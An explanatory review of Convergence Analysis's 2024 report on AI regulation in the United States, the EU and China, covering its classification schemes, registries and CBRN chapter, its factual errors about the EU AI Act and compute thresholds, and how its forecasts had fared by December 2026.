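# Convergence Analysis's "2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape" as an introduction to AI governance

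## What is the report, and how was it made?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Between late 2022 and early 2024, the United States, the European Union and China all issued major rules on AI, using different legal forms and vocabularies. *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon, compares those rules for people who do not already know them. Convergence Analysis, a non-profit research group, published the 75-page report in May 2024.

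The report is a landscape review, which surveys the rules in force or proposed at a stated date, rather than a tracker, which is updated as the law changes. According to Convergence Analysis's *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, it was the group's most-read publication of 2024. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety and policy, also added it to its AI governance curriculum, so it has probably introduced a fair number of people to the subject.

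### Convergence Analysis and the two authors

Convergence began in 2017 as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain on strategy for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In March 2024 Convergence Analysis launched as a think tank with a team of ten and three programmes, which covered possible futures for AI, governance recommendations and public awareness. The governance programme produced the report. The organisation is small, with nine staff and a budget of $950,000 for 2024. Its money came from individual philanthropists and from grant-makers also concerned about existential risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

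The choice of topics reflects the report's aim. Cheng and McKernon give whole sections to testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, to government registers of models, and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. A law firm surveying AI regulation would probably give a lot of room to liability and copyright instead. In their conclusion, they call their own commentary lightweight and "fairly impartial". That describes most of it reasonably well, but not the CBRN section, where they argue that these hazards should be a top global priority and call existing regulation "wholly insufficient". Convergence openly lists advocacy alongside research in its self-description at the front of the report.

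Cheng, who led the governance research, previously worked in software. According to the biography in the report, Cheng has a computer science degree from Princeton, worked at Google Hardware on the first real-time translation feature for its Pixel Buds earphones, and was one of the first engineers at Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company. McKernon has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Manchester and had been a science writer since 2020, covering subjects from particle physics to existential risk. Neither biography mentions legal training.

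These backgrounds show in the writing. The section on disclosures has a good short explanation of how a watermark can be hidden in the last, least important digit of a binary number, and why methods that work on an image's frequencies survive compression better. The report's main example of regulators forcing a new technology into old categories is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's treatment of cryptocurrencies. The legal passages are plainer. They mostly list articles and paraphrase each one, and are best read as notes by careful non-lawyers.

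### A primer, for reading one topic at a time

In its March 2024 launch statement, Convergence argued that anyone who wanted an informed position on AI policy had to spend many weeks working through dozens of scattered resources. It said people came away with different vocabularies and priorities, which made agreement harder. Convergence intended the report to address this as a broad primer for researchers, policymakers and "individuals new to AI governance".

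Cheng and McKernon advised against reading the report straight through. They meant it as a reference, to be read a little at a time by someone who wants to understand a topic such as incident reporting. They also expected it to go out of date, and pointed readers to Convergence Analysis's website for later versions.

Cheng and McKernon also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet produced a detailed comparison of these laws or a breakdown of them by topic, and Convergence Analysis (2024) called the report "first-of-its-kind" in its release post. That is a bit generous, since *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a later paper that proposes a taxonomy of AI regulation, cites at least six scholarly works on the subject from 2021 to 2023. But it also finds that most of that scholarship concentrated on the substance of each framework and neglected patterns across jurisdictions, which partly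 supports Cheng and McKernon's claim. They mainly added a layout that compares three governments on one topic at a time, in a few pages each.

### From forum posts to a collected edition

Convergence Analysis first published the material as a series of posts on its own website, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The last two are discussion sites with many readers in AI safety. In the first post, on incident reporting, it promised about ten posts and a collected report at the end, and asked readers to point out errors and omissions. The eight posts after the first came out in under eight weeks, according to LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page, and the collected edition followed on 28 May.

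| Section of the report | Pages | What it covers | First posted (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of AI Regulations | 7–16 | Ways to classify AI systems and organise regulators | 7 May |
| AI Evaluation & Risk Assessments | 17–26 | Tests of what models can do and how they might cause harm | 19 March |
| AI Model Registries | 27–31 | Government databases in which developers must enter certain models or algorithms | 22 March |
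| AI Incident Reporting | 32–37 | Duties and channels for reporting harm, or near harm, from AI | before 19 March |
| Open-Source AI Models | 38–45 | Rules for models that developers release for anyone to use and modify | 29 April |
| Cybersecurity of Frontier AI Models | 46–53 | Protection of user data, training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) | 25 April |
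| AI Discrimination Requirements | 54–59 | Rules against bias in hiring, lending, public benefits and similar decisions | 4 April |
| AI Disclosures | 60–66 | Labels, watermarks and publication of training data | 29 March |
| AI and CBRN Hazards | 67–74 | AI's possible part in weapons of mass destruction and related accidents | 10 May |

The section on structure comes first in the report and supplies much of its vocabulary, but it was published second to last. This explains some inconsistencies and mistakes. The evaluations section still refers to the EU's "draft AI Act", although the opening section describes the law as adopted. In the open-source section, the heading over the legal summary is a question about incident reporting policies, evidently left over from another chapter.

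The two versions of the incident reporting chapter give some idea of how much Convergence revised. The collected edition adds definitions of "accident" and "near-miss", and explains that the confidential reporting system in US aviation, which the post had praised, supplements a mandatory one for accidents. The post had also offered OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, as an example of incident reporting working well. The collected edition adds an estimate that OSHA reduced worker injuries by about four percent, which is a modest effect. The passages on Chinese, EU and US law barely changed.

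According to the acknowledgements, four people, including Kristoffersson, edited the report extensively. Three outside reviewers, Ben Harack, Melissa Hopkins and Sean McGregor, also reviewed it, "particularly on the topics of Incident Reporting and CBRN risks". The acknowledgements mention no outside review focused on the summaries of EU or Chinese law, where the report's two writers, who are not lawyers, might have needed it most.

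The report has no methods section, but its links show roughly how the authors worked. They relied on English translations of Chinese rules, mainly from China Law Translate and Stanford University's DigiChina project. They often linked to unofficial websites that reproduce the EU AI Act, and to White House pages for US policy. For background, they used commentary from think tanks, law firms, newspapers and forum posts. They acknowledge what they could not learn from this desk research. For example, Chinese developers must file a security self-assessment with the government, but Cheng and McKernon report that they could not find out what it must contain.

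### The laws underneath

Nearly all of the legal content comes from seven instruments, which return in section after section.

The most important US policy is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required federal agencies to produce standards, guidance and reports on AI. It also required companies that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, sets out five non-binding principles for automated systems, such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the chip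 export controls, which are binding, on 7 October 2022 to stop sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The EU put almost all of its AI rules into one law, the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems in areas like employment, education and critical infrastructure. Limited-risk systems mostly face transparency duties, and the rest are largely unregulated. After the current wave of chatbots began, legislators added separate provisions for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the EU's term for models that people can use for many tasks.

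China's three sets of rules each cover one kind of technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led all three. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, first published in August 2021, cover systems that rank and recommend content. They created a registry that providers must join within ten days of launch if their algorithm could sway public opinion. The Deep Synthesis Provisions of November 2022 cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, and require labels and user identity checks. The Interim Generative AI Measures of July 2023 were a response to ChatGPT. They extend the earlier rules to large language models offered to the public, and set duties on training data, discrimination and political content.

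Cheng and McKernon take their working definition of AI from IBM rather than from any of these laws. The definition is deliberately broad and covers roughly any program that has learned from data to recognise patterns or make decisions without further human help.

### How a section works

The section on incident reporting is a good example of the template. It first defines incident reporting and explains that such a system is needed because regulators and developers can learn from failures only if somebody records them. It then describes precedents from other industries. In US aviation, anyone can report a safety problem confidentially to NASA, and workers who do so typically get limited immunity. OSHA, by contrast, investigates reports of unsafe workplaces and fines the companies responsible.

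The report then describes the law in each jurisdiction. China had draft measures that would require operators to report cybersecurity incidents in the top three of four severity grades within an hour. Under the EU AI Act, developers must report "serious incidents", such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authors found no US law or bill on databases of AI incidents, only instructions in Executive Order 14110 for two federal departments to start collecting reports on AI-related theft of intellectual property and on clinical errors.

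The last part, "Convergence's Analysis", is a series of headline claims, each with a few supporting points. In it, the authors predict that within two to three years all three governments will require severe incidents to be reported. They also name things they thought nobody was yet building for AI, including a confidential reporting channel like the one in aviation.

Other sections follow this plan more loosely. The section on structure compares ways of regulating and then describes each government's strategy. The open-source section surveys the debate over whether developers should release powerful models at all, instead of giving industrial precedents. Sections depart from the plan most in their expectations for the next one to five years, which the introduction says every section will include. The sections on evaluations, incident reporting and discrimination make forecasts with dates.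 The open-source and disclosure sections describe only general tendencies that would be hard to score, such as continued disagreement over open models.

### What the report leaves out

Cheng and McKernon say they chose three jurisdictions because these have authority over nearly all leading AI labs and infrastructure. That seems fair for a short primer, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The report gives the United Kingdom its own heading only in the evaluations section, with a few lines on a bill in the House of Lords and the government's new AI Safety Institute.

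The report also has no section on some subjects, including job loss, which comes first in the introduction's list of threats from AI. Cheng has since moved to work on that subject. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI* introduces Cheng as Director of Research at the Windfall Trust and covers labour displacement, inequality, and new tax and welfare models.

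The omission of US state law is harder to defend. The report's 75 pages include none and do not explain why. Linklaters' *Mid-year update developments in the global regulatory approach to AI* could already cite an AI policy act in Utah, an AI bias law in New York and, most recently, an AI act in Colorado with a classification system similar to the EU's. Colorado's law is about algorithmic discrimination, which has a full section in the report. The US entry in that section consists of the Blueprint and Executive Order 14110, both of which the report describes as non-binding on this point. New York City, meanwhile, already required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias.

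## How does the report compare the United States, the European Union and China?

Cheng and McKernon begin the comparison with a vocabulary for describing AI laws. A government regulating AI has to decide how to classify AI systems, whom the rules should bind, who is responsible for harm (the developer, the business that deploys a model or the customer who uses it) and how much innovation to give up for safety. They concentrate on classification, which is hard because the three governments use different terms for the same kind of system. The model behind a chatbot may count as "general-purpose AI" in EU law, as a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110 and as "generative AI" in China.

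### Four ways to sort AI systems

One way to classify AI systems is by application. A tool that helps doctors treat patients falls under health privacy law, and a tool that filters CVs falls under discrimination law. This is intuitive, and a lot of existing law already works that way. But a new use may not fit any existing category, and a large language model can be useful in many fields at once. EU legislators faced this problem when ChatGPT appeared, and added separate provisions on general-purpose AI.

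Governments can also classify AI models by compute, the amount of computation used to train them. Regulators who do this assume that the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to cause harm, since the abilities of large models rise closely with training data and compute. But Cheng and McKernon note that research, algorithm design and data quality also matter a lot. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different abilities, and a threshold that made sense one year may work poorly the next.

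Classification by risk is the loosest of the schemes because it leaves open how to measure risk. The EU AI Act mostly relies on use, and Executive Order 14110 relies on compute. The AI company Anthropic has proposed another measure in its Responsible Scaling Policies, under which developers test models for specific dangerous abilities and limit further development depending on the results. Cheng and McKernon list no drawback at this point, but in their chapter on evaluations they write that adequate safety tests for advanced models did not yet exist. Without such tests, classification by risk is hardly a separate scheme, since it relies on use and compute as proxies.

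China treats AI models as one kind of algorithm, alongside recommendation systems and translation features. This lets AI rules form part of a wider package of law on digital technology. But according to the report, the definition is so broad that a company often has to submit separate, detailed filings for many algorithms.

Governments can also combine schemes, as the United States did with compute and application in Executive Order 14110. The order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

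### Where the rules apply, and who enforces them

The point of regulation is the place in the supply chain where a government applies its rules. Cheng and McKernon advise governments to choose a point where they have influence and can enforce rules easily. American companies held 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so chip exports were an effective place for the US to intervene. The US had little or no binding regulation further along the chain, on the design, sharing or sale of models. The EU intervenes at that later point by putting duties on organisations that publish models for commercial use.

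The report then compares centralised and decentralised enforcement. A single agency can pool money and expertise and agree one framework with the AI labs. But it may apply one rule to fields as different as medicine and hiring without understanding either, or come under the influence of the companies it oversees. Spreading the work over many agencies brings in specialists, but it leaves each agency with fewer resources, and there may be no agency responsible for a new problem such as deepfakes. Agencies may also force a new technology into old categories, as in the cryptocurrency example.

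The trade-off between horizontal and vertical rules is similar. One law for all uses of AI gives developers a clear structure and makes compliance simpler, but legislators may regulate too broadly before they understand the field. Separate rules for recommendation algorithms or deepfakes are easier to write and enforce, but they work less well for models that span several domains, and over time they can contradict each other. Apart from the cryptocurrency case, Cheng and McKernon offer little evidence on how often these failures happen, so the lists are best used as questions to ask about a law.

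### Three portraits

Cheng and McKernon infer China's priorities mostly from the subjects its rules cover and how the rules are worded. The Cyberspace Administration regulated recommendation systems, deepfakes and chatbots as each became a public issue, but did not address AI in healthcare, employment, policing or the courts. Cheng and McKernon expected a general Artificial Intelligence Law to combine these rules, because Chinese internet regulation had developed the same way, with narrow rules in the 2000s and a broad Cybersecurity Law in 2017. All three sets of AI rules refer to "Core Socialist Values", and the Deep Synthesis Provisions tell providers to "adhere to the correct political direction". They conclude that the Chinese government strongly prioritises social control.

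Convergence Analysis also argues that such vague language gives the regulator wide discretion. In the earlier forum version, it wrote that the language "allows for arbitrary enforcement". The collected report softens this to "broad and perhaps arbitrary enforcement", which is sensible because the chapter cites no enforcement case.

The report presents the EU's approach as one broad law that protects citizens. The law's high-risk list covers areas such as education, employment, migration and the courts, where a bad decision can deprive someone of an opportunity or a legal right. Any citizen can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on sale. Companies get few protections, and fines run from 1.5 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, or a fixed sum in the millions of euros if that is higher. Cheng and McKernon expected the law to shape practice far outside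 Europe, as the EU's data protection law had done. They also mentioned criticism from member countries that the law could stifle innovation.

In the US, a gridlocked Congress left AI regulation to the president and the agencies. Executive orders cannot allocate new money, and a later president can easily reverse them. The US could, however, regulate hardware directly because it had the chip industry, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Cheng and McKernon conclude that US policy strongly prioritises an AI arms race with China. Their main reason is that the only binding US actions, the chip export controls, were explicitly aimed at China.

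That premise does not fit the rest of the report very well, because Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report on their largest models. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* includes the order in a study of binding law because of that requirement. If the order also counts as binding, the US government appears to have had at least two concerns, competition with China and dangerous models. The registries chapter comes closer to this view.

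### Model registries

Cheng and McKernon compare model registries to the system for medicines, where regulators collect basic facts about a drug, require clinical trials before sale and watch for problems afterwards. They expect registries to develop in a similar way. Once a government knows which models exist, it can add requirements for safety tests or incident reporting, or even a power to disable a model.

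China's registry is the oldest and broadest of the three. Providers must file their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The registry began with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos on TikTok, and later rules extended it to synthetic media and generative AI.

The EU AI Act requires developers to register high-risk systems in a database that the European Commission maintains. Each entry contains basic information, such as contact details for the company's representative. Cheng and McKernon think officials will use the database mainly as a contact directory, alongside the Act's much heavier requirements for these systems.

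The US reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total and computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that maximum would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures, red-teaming results and who held the model weights. The report puts GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, at about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, so Cheng and McKernon expected the duty to affect only the next generation of models.

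The report infers each government's priorities from these lists. Chinese officials ask about algorithms that can influence public opinion, which suggests that they care about political control. The EU asks about systems that can affect access to services such as education and healthcare, which suggests a concern for citizens' rights. The US asked about the largest models and their security, but set the threshold above every model then in use. The report interprets this as a sign that Washington wanted to contain the risks and prevent theft without slowing American labs.

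This comparison is probably the most useful one in the report for a beginner, but it is a little too neat. In the open-source chapter, Cheng and McKernon mention that EU developers should notify the AI Office when a general-purpose model passes certain thresholds, but the registries chapter leaves this out. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes this as a duty to register and gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, roughly the level of GPT-4. So the EU also collected information on the most powerful models, and its threshold was ten times lower than the US one. Cheng and McKernon write that US registration depended "solely" on raw performance and not on any use. Yet the threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests a specific worry about how those models might be used.

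### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards

The three governments differ most in the report's chapter on CBRN hazards. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could produce dangerous nuclear, chemical or biological output. It also required Homeland Security to work with outside experts to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and the Defense Department to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

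The most concrete measures concerned synthetic DNA and RNA, which researchers can order by mail. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make funding conditional on researchers buying from suppliers that follow it.

Cheng and McKernon found that the EU's rules mention these hazards once, in passing, when discussing general-purpose models with systemic risk. They found no mention of them in China's three sets of rules.

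This seems a fair comparison of wording, but it is weaker evidence of how seriously each government takes the problem. The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them adversarially and to assess and mitigate those risks. That general duty could well cover help with making a biological weapon, especially since the passage on systemic risk mentions the subject. For the United States, the chapter also includes policies on DNA orders and research on dangerous pathogens, which are not AI rules in the ordinary sense, but it does not examine whether China and the EU have equivalent laws on laboratories or weapons.

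### Can anyone read motives off a legal text?

Chun and colleagues, who compared the same three jurisdictions in October 2024, counted the requirements in Executive Order 14110 by policy area. They found 29 on the federal government's own use of AI, 27 on safety and security, 21 on innovation and competition, six on international leadership, and only four on support for workers. There was no category for rivalry with China. They say the counts give a loose sense of priorities. A subject may need many separate tasks without being especially important. The order gives a different picture of US priorities from Cheng and McKernon's, but it does not refute their argument, which rests on the export controls.

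Another difficulty is that a government rarely has one motive. According to Chun and colleagues, the EU AI Act began as product-safety law, and the European Parliament insisted on adding fundamental rights against pressure from the Commission. French president Emmanuel Macron lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. The threshold of 10²⁵ was reportedly a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. "The EU prioritises rights" is a reasonable summary of the result, but the institutions that negotiated it wanted different things. Many groups also shape Chinese rules, including mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks.

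The Chinese text also gives mixed evidence of priorities. The Interim Generative AI Measures require providers to take effective steps against discrimination by race, sex, age, health and other characteristics, while the two American policies in the report's discrimination chapter were non-binding on this point. If priorities are inferred from the text, China deserves some credit for this. But Cheng and McKernon report that the Chinese authorities dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags from the final version of the earlier recommendation rules. Their reading of China is still the best supported of the three, because the rules are explicit about their political aims. The idea that Washington chose 10²⁶ to avoid slowing its labs is more of a guess.

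The report's picture of the United States also depends on leaving out the states. Chun and colleagues devote much of their paper to SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the report came out. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to have annual outside audits, be able to shut a model down completely, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected to standards based only on size and compute, and wanted the rules to consider whether companies use a system in high-risk settings. The report's distinction between classifying AI systems by compute and by application describes this disagreement well,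 although the report doesn't cover the bill.

### How centralised are the EU and China?

Cheng and McKernon describe the EU AI Act as a law "implemented by a centralized body", the European AI Office, but their own account of the Act does not really support this. In the evaluations chapter, they write that national market surveillance authorities assess systems that present a risk, and that developers must correct or withdraw non-compliant systems. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* also calls EU enforcement "largely centralized", but describes the AI Office as leading only on general-purpose models and mostly advising and supporting elsewhere. It also warns of uneven enforcement capacity between countries.

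The EU AI Act is more accurately described as a central law with split enforcement, so the report's warning about thinly stretched agencies applies to the EU as well as the US.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* puts China at the extreme centralised end because the Cyberspace Administration coordinates regulation so tightly. Chun and colleagues instead see a hybrid of strict written rules and fairly lax enforcement. In their account, the authorities expect full compliance from giants such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, but informally give smaller innovative companies more room and intervene, sometimes harshly, when something looks destabilising.

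Chun and colleagues report that China had registered only 546 AI models by March 2024, about seventy of them large language models. They treat the low number as a sign that strict regulation slows innovation, and contrast it with the more than 500,000 open-source models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The comparison is weak because anyone can upload a variant of a model to Hugging Face without offering a service to the public. The Chinese count would also be low if many small companies never registered. Cheng and McKernon describe the filing rules, but the rules alone cannot show how many companies actually file.

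### A stricter scheme

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* tries to make this kind of comparison more systematic. It covers Canada and Brazil as well as the report's three jurisdictions, and assesses five laws and bills on the same eleven metrics. These include whether the measure has become law, whom it covers, how officials enforce it, what penalties they can impose and how far civil society and industry took part. The research team kept only metrics it could assess with little discretion, and had experts check the results. The fixed list makes absences easy to see, such as the lack of third-party audits in China's generative AI rules, or the fact that Executive Order 14110 provided no fines of its own.

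The distinction between ex ante and ex post rules would have been a useful addition to the report. Ex ante rules apply before a product reaches the public, as with the EU's checks on high-risk systems. The US has traditionally relied on ex post rules, which apply after something has gone wrong, through lawsuits or penalties. Executive Order 14110 moved some way towards the ex ante approach by requiring companies to report on large models in advance.

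*Comparing Apples to Oranges* also qualifies some of the report's labels. No framework is purely horizontal or vertical, and the EU AI Act works alongside separate laws on products such as medical devices. The paper places China between horizontal and vertical because the country's rules on particular technologies rest on broader statutes.

A stricter scheme still requires judgement. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies China as regulating types of technology regardless of use, whereas Cheng and McKernon and Chun and colleagues both describe China as regulating by use. All three are looking at largely the same rules, but one can reasonably call a deepfake either a technology or a use. The strictness also narrows the comparison. The taxonomy scores only one US measure, Executive Order 14110, so it leaves out the chip export controls, which were binding and which Cheng and McKernon put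 at the centre of American policy.

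## Which of its statements and forecasts have held up?

The report makes claims about the law as of May 2024, about what governments would do next, and about what AI systems could do. Much of the legal summary was accurate when the report came out, but some was already wrong, mostly in the description of the EU AI Act.

### Mistakes at publication

Cheng and McKernon write that the EU formally adopted the Act in March 2024. The European Parliament voted for it that month, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also had to approve it and did so on 21 May, a week before the collected report came out. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

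That late publication fairly excuses some of the errors. Cheng and McKernon had to work from drafts that kept changing. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, mentions a corrigendum, or official set of corrections, that the Parliament announced in mid-April. As a result, many of the report's article numbers don't match the final Act. The rule on serious incidents, for example, is Article 62 in the report and Article 73 in the law. Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces a version dated 14 May with the new number, so a better text existed by late May, but all nine chapters were already online by then.

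The report also cites recitals as articles. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose, and they create no duties on their own. Cheng and McKernon call 60h and 60m articles, although both are recitals in the drafts, and they write that two other recitals "require" developers to disclose copyrighted training material. This makes parts of the law look more binding than they are. The one mention of CBRN hazards they found in the Act is in recital 60m, which explains what systemic risk means and does not set a rule about weapons.

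The report makes two larger mistakes that are harder to excuse. The first is its claim that developers must report serious incidents to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Supervisor has that role only for AI systems that EU institutions use, which may explain the confusion. Convergence Analysis made the same mistake in its first forum post, so the error went uncorrected for at least ten weeks, despite an outside review that paid particular attention to incident reporting.

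The other mistake is the statement that all high-risk systems must pass a third-party assessment before release. As enacted in 2024, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires this for only some of them. A provider of a biometric system can check its own product if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment the product already needs. In the other seven high-risk areas, which include education, employment and the courts, only the provider checks the system.

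Algolia's *Article 43*, which seems to be a copy of an earlier draft, contains the same exemption, so the error probably didn't come from relying on an old text. The report also contradicts its previous sentence, which says that developers may "self-assess and self-certify". A newcomer could easily conclude that an independent expert will check every CV filter sold in Europe.

Much of what Cheng and McKernon could not find out about China's security assessments was already public, at least for generative AI. In February 2024, about three weeks before the evaluations chapter first went online, China's cybersecurity standards committee released TC260-003. The document lists 31 safety risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model's answers must be acceptable at least 90 percent of the time. They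 also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. The report was partly right, since companies' completed assessments are still private and the document doesn't cover recommendation algorithms, but it missed the most concrete testing rules that any of the three governments had.

The report's finding that no US law or bill dealt with databases of AI incidents holds only at the federal level, since California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, which included an incident-reporting requirement.

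### Operations and operations per second

Cheng and McKernon sometimes confuse FLOP (the total number of operations in a training run) with FLOP/s (operations per second) when they describe Executive Order 14110. The order set its threshold for models in FLOP and its threshold for computing clusters in FLOP/s. The registries chapter gets both right, but the cybersecurity chapter gives the model threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, and the opening chapter makes a similar mistake.

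The two thresholds fit together like this:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That assumes the cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40 percent, the training run would take about a month.

If the model threshold were a speed, it would be a million times higher than the one for clusters. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster would need about 100,000 of these chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, but a hundred billion to reach 10²⁶, so the rule would have applied to nobody. This is a small error in a long report, but compute thresholds are one of the main things a beginner would read it to learn about.

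### The law in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than eight months after the report came out. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that a new order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI" followed. Every chapter of the report discusses Biden's order, and the US part of nearly every chapter is mainly about it, so those parts are now largely out of date. Cheng and McKernon had expected the order's reporting requirement to start affecting new models in 2024 or 2025, but it was revoked before most of those models were released.

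The threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived in state law. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to developers of models above that threshold. It requires the largest of these developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

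The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A proposed ten-year moratorium on them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies have to follow these laws unless a court or Congress intervenes. The report's omission of state laws is therefore a bigger gap now than it was in 2024.

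The EU AI Act remains in force, but its main requirements have been delayed. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amending law postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and education to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

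One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but according to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. But the delay is substantial for anyone who expected these rules to protect them in 2026.

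Other parts of the Act do apply. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. A ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect this month, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Cheng and McKernon describe the high-risk duties as "strict and binding" but never say when they would start. A short timeline would have made the report much less misleading about what the Act did in practice.

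China's approach has changed least. It kept its separate rules for particular technologies and added more, including one on labelling AI-generated content. No general AI law appeared in 2024, and legislators instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. Cheng and McKernon had cited that law as their example of how China eventually combines narrow rules into a broad one.

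### Scoring the forecasts

Many of the report's forecasts are too vague to score. The ones below have either a date or a fairly clear outcome. The first is more a warning about executive orders in general than a forecast, but it turned out to be the most useful.

| Forecast | Due | Score in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new president can easily reverse executive orders | No date | Met | Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of the new term |
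| China publishes a general AI Law | Late 2024 | Failed | An article in the Cybersecurity Law came instead |
| The US, EU and China all require reports of severe AI incidents | 2026–2027 | Partly met | The US has state laws only, and China's rules are about cybersecurity |
| International bodies for incident reporting come under discussion | 2026–2027 | Partly met | The OECD has proposed a common reporting format, but not a new body |
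| Class actions begin over biased algorithms | 2029 | Met | *Mobley v. Workday* |
| A US court sets a standard test for algorithmic bias | 2029 | Still open | No settled test yet |
| Legislators demand more third-party safety evaluations | 2029 | Partly met | Companies have agreed to outside audits, but few laws require them |

The forecast on incident reporting is the most detailed, and its deadline is May 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act normally gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

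These duties cover high-risk systems, however, so they will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules start in December 2027. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for its guidance and only opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The EU still meets the forecast because, since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

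China finalized its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, and they took effect that November. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, as in the draft that Cheng and McKernon described, but ordinary network operators have four. The rules are not specifically about AI, but Cheng and McKernon had said that such rules would count, which makes the forecast rather easy to meet. The rules would not cover a chatbot that gives someone lethal advice without any security failure.

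In the United States, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires a report within 72 hours. No equivalent federal statute exists, so the forecast has held for the US only in the sense that most of the leading American labs do business in these two states.

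International work on AI incidents had started before the report came out. The OECD published definitions of AI incidents on 6 May 2024, according to Karathanasis, and proposed a common reporting framework in February 2025. Definitions and a shared format are much less than the aviation and nuclear incident-reporting systems that Cheng and McKernon had in mind, but they are a necessary first step.

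The forecast on class actions was safer than it looked, because Derek Mobley had already sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, in February 2023, more than a year before the report. He alleged that the software's screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which is similar to a class action except that people have to opt in. The ruling was procedural and didn't establish that the software was biased. The second half of the forecast, that a court would create a standard way to measure bias, remains open, and it matters more for developers who want to know what is legal.

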